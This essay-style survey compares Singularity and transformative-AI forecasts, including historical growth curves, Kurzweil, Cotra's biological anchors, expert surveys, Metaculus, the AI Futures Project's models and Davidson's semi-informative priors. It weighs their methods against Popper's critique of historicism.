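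Popper also argued that no society can predict its own future knowledge, and so cannot predict a history that depends on it. Singularity forecasters can partly answer this, because they predict the pace of discovery rather than its content. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors for decades without knowing in advance how they would do it. But some discoveries change the pace itself. Effective contraception helped end one trend, and a machine that could do all AI research might start another. Forecasters most need to foresee discoveries like these, but a fitted curve contains no information about them.

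Popper accepted what he called technological predictions, which tell people how to achieve something, such as building a shelter that will survive a typhoon. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the Singularity on the border between technological prediction and prophecy, because people would have to bring it about by their own ingenuity, yet it is supposed to lie beyond the permanent limits of their reason. Models of AI research are closer to the predictions Popper accepted, since they calculate what follows if machines do the research and ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. They become prophecy only when someone attaches a date without evidence that those conditions will hold.

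Popper's critics have asked whether anyone believes in historicism as he described it. In *Historical Laws*, a reviewer of his book complained in 1959 of often being unable to identify the theory under attack. According to the Stanford entry, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible. Among Singularity writers, however, the view he attacked is easy to find. Fisher and Severini describe a 1983 article in which Vinge was more certain that the Singularity would come than how, and called the technical process "not important".

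### Failed predictions and Snooks's charge

For Popper, a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he complained that Marxism had made real predictions, but that when these failed, its supporters added new hypotheses to explain the failures away. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard was too simple. He argued that if astronomers had not found Neptune where Newton's theory predicted, they would have blamed the atmosphere or an unseen belt of asteroids before doubting the theory.

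A forecaster may reasonably revise a failed forecast if the revision makes a new prediction that could also fail. Modis's latest curve meets this condition, because it will be wrong if no milestone occurs around 2050.

In 2020 Graeme Snooks, whose factor of three Panov had cited in support, charged Singularity theory with historicism. In the title of his chapter, he asks whether the Singularity is a scientific concept or "the Metaphysical Construct of Historicism". According to Fisher and Severini, he considers the models of Kurzweil and others insufficient to support their conclusions and wants a more dynamic one. *Fresh Look at the Global History*, Harper's (2020) review of the book containing the chapter, reports that Snooks finds the true long-term trend to be exponential, not hyperbolic.

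An exponential trend would have no finite-time singularity, but it would still be one trend fitted to a history that has happened only once. Popper's objection therefore also applies to Snooks if he uses the trend to predict. Dobrolyubov, another contributor to the book, accepts the hyperbolic pattern but questions the rate of change near its end. His model puts the singularity in the year 3930, so forecasters who agree that history follows a hyperbola can still differ by nearly two thousand years about the date.

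### Random spread and driven trends

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that maximum complexity could rise even if evolution had no tendency to produce it. In *Full House* (1996), he imagined a drunk staggering at random between the wall of a bar and a gutter. The drunk cannot pass through the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter, although no step favours that direction. Life likewise began near a lower limit of complexity, with cells about as simple as cells can be. Its lineages had room to spread only towards greater complexity, so the maximum rose while most organisms remained bacteria.

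Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the wall and take random steps of equal size. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 steps from the wall and the farthest is about 34. After 10,000 steps, the average is about 80 and the farthest about 340. The maximum rises without any drive toward complexity, but a hundred times as many steps move it only ten times as far. For a fixed number of lineages, the percentage growth rate of maximum complexity falls even if each step away from the wall multiplies complexity by the same factor. Gould's argument can therefore explain why maximum complexity rises, but this simple version of it cannot explain why the rise would accelerate.

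Biologists can also test whether a trend is only random spread. In 1994 Daniel McShea called such trends passive and contrasted them with driven trends, in which change favours one direction. In a driven trend, the minimum usually rises along with the maximum, and descendants tend to exceed their ancestors even in groups far from the lower limit.

The results differ from one feature to another. McShea compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors and found no general bias towards greater complexity. Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues reported in 2008 that the limbs of crustaceans had become more specialised in many separate lineages, which suggests a drive. Noel Heim and colleagues reported in 2015 that, across more than 17,000 genera of marine animals, average body volume had increased about 150-fold since the Cambrian period, more than random drift could explain. The increase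 occurred mostly because classes with larger animals had diversified more.

The three studies found driven trends, but only in particular features of particular groups. None measured all of life, and body size is not a measure of complexity. Selection can also drive a trend without any goal. Random spread is a poor explanation for trends in technology, because people deliberately keep and copy inventions that work.

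### Assumed patterns on both sides

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Fisher and Severini classify Vinge and Kurzweil as strong, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as weak because he makes the outcome conditional on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible.

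They suspect that the weak version depends partly on the strong one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68 per cent of respondents to one of these surveys came from conferences its creators had run, and only 31 per cent of those invited replied. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to answer.

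In the survey, respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence, while those who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. The ten-year difference is noticeable but too small to attribute the whole forecast to the choice of conferences. The most-cited researchers may also have absorbed Singularity ideas, though Fisher and Severini do not test this directly.

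Sceptics who rely on S-curves also assume a pattern. Fisher and Severini object that Modis applies one rule to all exponential growth, even though the processes involved are very different. A ceiling makes sense for the percentage of people who use the internet, because it cannot exceed 100, but fitting a logistic curve to technology as a whole assumes that a ceiling exists.

Fisher and Severini seem too pessimistic in concluding that the debate depends on questions science may never fully answer, including the path technology will take. Measurements have already shown that population stopped following its hyperbolic curve and that computing prices fell more slowly than Kurzweil's formula predicted. Such measurements can rule out particular forecasts, even though they cannot show what technology will do in the long run.

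The belief that transformative AI is inevitable may also affect what happens. Companies and governments that expect someone to build it have a reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini think that if such AI does become inevitable, this belief will be a large part of the reason. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". If forecasts of the Singularity have this effect, even a correct date would not show that history had already been heading toward it.

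Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds the language of inevitability in two 2024 essays by heads of AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both essays present the arrival of advanced AI as part of a story of historical and moral progress, which Barkett calls "teleological naturalization". His close reading of the two texts is evidence about how executives argue, but it doesn't test their forecasts.

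### Comparison with religious prophecy

Critics often call Kurzweil's argument religious, and he has sometimes played along. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Like many prophecies, his forecast promises a transformed world and an escape from death within the lifetimes of some of his readers.

Some religious prophets also used arithmetic. William Miller, an American farmer and Baptist preacher, read the 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as years, counted them from 457 BC, and expected Christ's return in about 1843. His followers later settled on 22 October 1844. When nothing visible happened, some concluded that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven.

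A forecast can resemble religious prophecy and still be true. Kurzweil relied on prices that anyone can check, unlike Miller, who relied on a text he considered infallible. The comparison is more damaging when a forecaster keeps the date but changes what is supposed to happen then. Korotayev came close to doing this with his 2018 singularity, though later evidence could contradict the slowdown he linked to it.

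### A verdict for each forecast

| Forecast | Cause that operates now | Result that would count as failure | Data chosen to lead to the end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | None, only a rule borrowed from physics | None clear | Hardly any data | Assumed direction |
| Von Foerster | Cooperation | Population far from the curve | No | Empirical and refuted |
| Kurzweil's computing prices | Better tools and more spending | Less computing per dollar than forecast | Little sign of it | Empirical and behind schedule |
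| Kurzweil's six epochs | None shown for the last epoch | None | Yes | Teleological |
| Modis | Competition for limited resources | No milestone around 2050 | Partly | Mixed |
| Panov and Korotayev | Population and invention, in human history only | For Korotayev, no human-level AI by 2029 | Partly | Mixed |
| Hanson | None that fixes the timing | None for a century or more | No | Empirical but very few cases |
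| Kremer and Roodman | More output, more people and more ideas | Growth that stops accelerating | No | Empirical, with a broken feedback |
| AI research models | AI that does AI research | Ideas that get harder to find too fast | No | Conditional prediction |
| Teilhard | None before the end of history | None | Yes | Teleological |
| Smart | An inherited programme that nobody has observed | Long-lasting alien beacons | Only one universe | Teleological with one test |
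| Erden | Reuse of existing parts | None for the acceleration | Partly | A cause without a measured trend |

Kurzweil appears twice because a reader can accept every price on his graph and still reject his epochs. Both contribute to his confidence that a new computing technology will be ready whenever the old one reaches its limits. His idea that technology is the next stage of evolution makes the next transition seem more certain than the record of past transitions alone can.

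Panov and Korotayev come closest to assuming that history has a direction when they place bacteria, dinosaurs and empires on a single trend. The feedback between population and invention explains only the human part of that trend, and much of the rest could result from how people choose milestones.

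## How these dates compare with other Singularity forecasts

Most people who extrapolated from history predicted a date, whether they relied on evidence or assumed that history was heading in a particular direction. Some of those dates have passed.

| Forecast | Data | Curve | What should happen | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | One break in history | Repeated square roots | Thought reaches its limit | 1921 or 2025 | Both passed |
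| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population | Hyperbola | Infinite population, if growth continues | 13 November 2026 | Passed, with about 8.3 billion people |
| Hanson, 2000 | World output, brain size | Series of exponentials | Output doubles in weeks | 2067–2075 | Open |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | Population, output | Hyperbola | Abrupt change of regime | 2052 ± 10 | Open |
| Panov, 2005 | Biospheric revolutions | Hyperbola | End of a four-billion-year cycle | 2004 ± 15 | Passed |
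| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computing prices | Double exponential | New machines have a billion times the power of all brains | 2045 | Open, prices behind schedule |
| Schmidhuber, 2007 | Great changes in human history | Halving intervals | Intervals shrink to nothing | About 2040 | Open |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Modis's and Panov's milestones | Hyperbola | Change slows down | 2027–2029 | Due soon |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output | Hyperbola with random shocks | Infinite output in the equation | 2047 ± 16 | Open, growth below the curve |
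| Grinin and colleagues, 2020 | Technological transitions | Hyperbola | Acceleration ends | About 2106 | Open |
| Jin and colleagues, 2025 | Counts of AI systems | Sum of S-curves | The AI wave fades | 2035–2040 | Open |
| Akaev and colleagues, 2025 | Evolutionary milestones | Hyperbola | Human-level AI | 2027–2029 | Due soon |
| Modis, 2026 | Human milestones | Logistic | Next milestone in a slowing series | About 2050 | Open, 2002 version failed |

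Only the 1960 forecast named a day. According to Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026), a Microsoft Outlook outage was the closest thing to an apocalypse that online commenters could find that day.

Seven of the thirteen central dates or ranges fall between 2027 and 2050, but they refer to different events. Korotayev first interpreted the years 2027 to 2029 as a sign of a slowdown. In later work with Akaev and Ilyin, he interpreted them as the arrival of human-level AI. Jin and colleagues expect AI progress to fade at about the time Schmidhuber's series reaches its limit. Kurzweil's and Roodman's dates are only two years apart, but Kurzweil's is for a ratio between machines and brains, while Roodman's is for an infinity that he doesn't expect to happen.

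Several of the forecasts also share data. People revise or forget dates that have passed, so most forecasts still in circulation give future dates. Other methods use evidence more directly related to AI.

### Computation compared with brains and evolution

Kurzweil compared computers with brains that already work. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a comparable machine. She was interested in "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, known as biological anchors, bases the estimate on natural processes that produced intelligence. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and budgets to estimate the year when someone could afford the training.

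Cotra's anchors range from about 10²⁴ to about 10⁴¹ operations. The lower, "lifetime" anchor is the computation a brain performs by its early thirties at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The higher one is her estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. If affordable computation grew tenfold every two years, with better algorithms included, the higher anchor would come within reach 34 years after the lower one. She gave most weight to values in between, based on training neural networks of roughly the brain's size, and got a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

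By 2023, developers had used more than 10²⁴ operations in a single training run, and the resulting model was not transformative by Ajeya Cotra's definition. This is evidence against the simplest form of her lifetime anchor, to which she had given little weight. It is little evidence for or against her other anchors.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses scaling laws instead of biology. These laws are measured relations between the computation used to train a model and the errors it makes. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's default inputs give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70 per cent chance of it by 2050. Those inputs extend past trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff. Scaling laws are better evidence than guesses about evolution, but forecasters must still decide how low a model's error rate has to be for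 it to replace a researcher.

### Surveys of experts

Expert surveys use judgment instead of equations, so their forecasts depend on the respondents' reasoning. Respondents to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 37 years. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,778 researchers answered nearly the same questions, and the even chance moved to 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

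The researchers also gave an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, which is 69 years after their date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The two dates ought to be close, because machines that could do every task that well could also do every job. At least one of the answers must be a poor guide to what the respondents believe, and the survey doesn't show which.

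The most recent large survey, from spring 2026, is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the valuable non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of predicting world events, gave 2047.

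The 2050 date is conditional. Multiplying the two answers gives an unconditional chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050, rising to 50 per cent in about 2057.

The same panel also forecast the level AI would reach by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance, which puts electricity at level 8, farming at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. This question comes closer to the Singularity than any definition of AGI does. On average, experts gave AI an 11 per cent chance of reaching level 10, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 per cent. Both groups thought level 8 the most likely. Among those who had also answered in 2025, the average expected level had risen by 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

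Nobody can score these long-range forecasts yet, but the same kinds of people have tended to underestimate AI progress in their short-range forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In spring 2026, the median expert expected METR's time horizon, at 80 per cent reliability, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

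That record is a reason to shift survey dates earlier, but it isn't enough to work out by how much. Systems can pass tests sooner than expected and still take a long time to replace professionals. Survey results also depend on who replies, as they did in the survey Bostrom relied on.

Expert forecasts are not fully independent of the historical method. Fisher and Severini argue that experts disagree about AI's future largely because they hold different views of how technology changes over time, and only partly because they disagree about AI itself.

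### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, an online platform, thousands of people forecast the same questions and can change their answers at any time. The criteria for each question are set in advance. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of one Metaculus question on another site, lists several tests that a single machine must pass. They include a two-hour Turing test by text, image and sound, with deliberately difficult questions, and assembling a complicated model car. The median forecast has moved back and forth.

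| Date of forecast | Median for general AI | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 – December 2041 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | – |

The first row gives the February 2025 forecast from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Over the next eight months, the expected wait grew from about five years to nearly eight, even though AI systems kept improving. A separate question about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests, had a median forecast of June 2028 in June 2026 and August 2028 a month later.

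Exact tests make a forecast simpler to settle but less relevant if the tests become outdated. The easier question refers to a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Prize, a contest that last ran in 2019. The general question requires a system to assemble a model car, but a system might transform research without doing so. The question would then give a date long after the event most people care about.

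The platform has a good record on short-term questions, but it may not do as well on distant ones. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but over less than a year. The Metaculus question on general AI can stay open until the end of 2199, so forecasters who are wrong about it may never find out.

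80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, though it rates none of them as especially reliable. It places AGI before 2030 within the range of expert opinion. On Metaculus, the trend toward shorter estimates reversed for a while during 2025.

### Scenario models built on current AI trends

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over the work of AI companies. It became known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of the near future. The title is the year its writers then thought most likely, but their medians were later because AI progress could fall behind that date by more years than it could run ahead of it.

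One of the project's milestones is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, a system the company would choose over even a team of the world's best human researchers. The forecast dates have moved both earlier and later.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
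| April 2025 | AI takes over coding and AI research | 2027 as the most likely year |
| About January 2026 | Fully autonomous coding | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo's even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reports the second of these forecasts, which also put superintelligence in 2034. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

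*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) presents the simplest of the project's models. The model uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift in August 2026 at 2, the doubling time of the excess at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028.

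| Assumption | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is only 1.04 | April 2030 |

The last row uses a figure from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. Kokotajlo regards the figure as roughly a lower bound. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. One survey of Anthropic's employees gave an uplift of 1.25, and another survey seven months later gave 4, but the first figure was a median among heavy users and the second was a geometric mean. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

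The project also dated the automated coder in two other ways, from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar answers. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence, but it is a weak one because he set the main parameters for all three by judgement. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously influenced their choices. In a separate check against the events described in *AI 2027*, the world was moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed.

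Three months later, the project's forecasters revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The update converts these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the project's most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

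Their several simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, because AI's contribution then had to grow more slowly than in most of those futures.

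This approach responds quickly to new evidence but relies heavily on one estimate. If the true figure were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2-fold, and most of the surprise would disappear. Anthropic had also reported no sustained doubling of its pace. If less than 4 per cent of a model's runs match what happened, something in the model is probably wrong, so the runs that do match may still be wrong about the future. Lifland and his colleagues looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say that modelling errors are possible but unlikely to change the main result.

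### Four points of comparison

| Family | Closeness of the data to AI | Effect of one choice | Correction by new results | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical curves | Mostly no data on AI | Decades, from the last milestone or the type of curve | Slow, except for population and output | Several dates passed, growth below the curves |
| Computation and brains | Measures one ingredient of AI | Decades, from the choice of anchor | Every year, through prices and training runs | Kurzweil's prices too optimistic, Cotra's median ten years earlier after two |
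| Expert surveys | Opinions of people who know AI | 69 years, from the wording | With each new survey | Too cautious about recent tests |
| Metaculus | Opinions about stated tests | About four years, from easier or harder tests | At any time | Untested on general AI |
| AI Futures Project | Measures of AI and its use in research | About two years, from the present uplift | Every few months | Scenario somewhat fast, then model surprised by METR's estimate |

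In the last family of forecasts, using an uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 more than doubles the wait, from 21 months to 44. That error is proportionally as large as many in the historical forecasts. This family looks the least sensitive when measured in years only because it forecasts the near future.

The November forecast's main advantage is that it can be proved wrong soon. It will have been wrong if no company has anything like a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and nobody has slowed development. Kurzweil's date can't be tested for another eighteen years, although the prices behind it can be checked now. For predicting when AI will take over research, measurements of AI research deserve the most weight, even if the present ones are rough. They are less useful for predicting what happens to the wider economy afterwards.

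### Predictions within a lifetime

Some critics explain all these dates by the age of the people who chose them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, she found that the predicted dates matched the years when those colleagues would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly later used anecdotal evidence to turn the idea into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most of the favourable predictions about a future technology fall just within the predictor's lifetime.

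Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of AI from a collection of 257. They used a strict version of the law, in which people expect AI at the very end of their lives. The law failed this test because the dates were spread widely on both sides of the predictors' life expectancy. However, more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to be proved wrong soon.

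The historical forecasters don't fit the law well either. Adams would have been 83 in 1921, and Schmidhuber will be 77 in 2040. But von Foerster would have turned 115 on his doomsday, and Hanson's dates fall when he would be well over 100. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, though he expects medicine to keep him alive. Hope may still have influenced some of them, but showing that a date is wrong requires finding a fault in the data or the argument.

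### History as a starting probability

Even if long-run history can't supply a date, it may still supply a starting probability, before any evidence about AI is considered. Growth of 30 per cent a year might seem impossible to someone who knew only the last two centuries, but less so to someone who also knew that growth rates had risen many times over with farming and again with industry.

Tom Davidson worked out a method of this kind in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". He set aside almost everything known about how AI works and treated each year of research as one attempt to build AGI. If the first attempt has a chance of 1/m, then after n failures the next has a chance of

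1/(n + m)

so every failure makes success a little less likely. The chance of at least one success in the next k years is

k/(n + m + k − 1)

Davidson counted each year from 1956, when AI became a research field, as an attempt to build AGI, which gave 64 failures by 2020. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 per cent. It is 9 per cent if the first-year chance was 1 in 100, and 1.5 per cent if it was 1 in 1,000. Davidson also counted attempts by the number of researchers or the amount of computation. Both have grown fast, so most of the attempts are recent or still to come, which raised the result. His central estimate was about 8 per cent.

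The weak point is the first-year chance, which Davidson chose by looking at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious research field tried to build, inventions that transformed work, and well-known mathematical conjectures. Critics object that the choice of comparison class determines the answer. Even a single class gives very different results depending on the unit used to count opportunities. One example is estimating the chance of a third great acceleration within the next hundred years from the two in Hanson's history of output, farming and industry.

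| Opportunities counted in | Accelerations so far | Chance of another within a century |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the earliest humans | 2 in 2 million | 0.01 per cent |
| Years since farming began | 2 in 12,000 | 1.7 per cent |
| Doublings of world output | 2 in about 27 | About a third |

The last row assumes about five doublings in the coming century, close to the present rate. It seems the most sensible of the three because inventions come from people and resources rather than the passing of time. But it relies on Hanson's estimates of ancient output and on a rate calculated from only two events.

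New evidence about AI should change any of these starting probabilities, but will not necessarily bring them closer together. Suppose two people see a result that is twenty times as likely if a third acceleration is coming as if it is not. The one who started at 1.7 per cent should move to 26 per cent, and the one who started at a third should move to 91 per cent.
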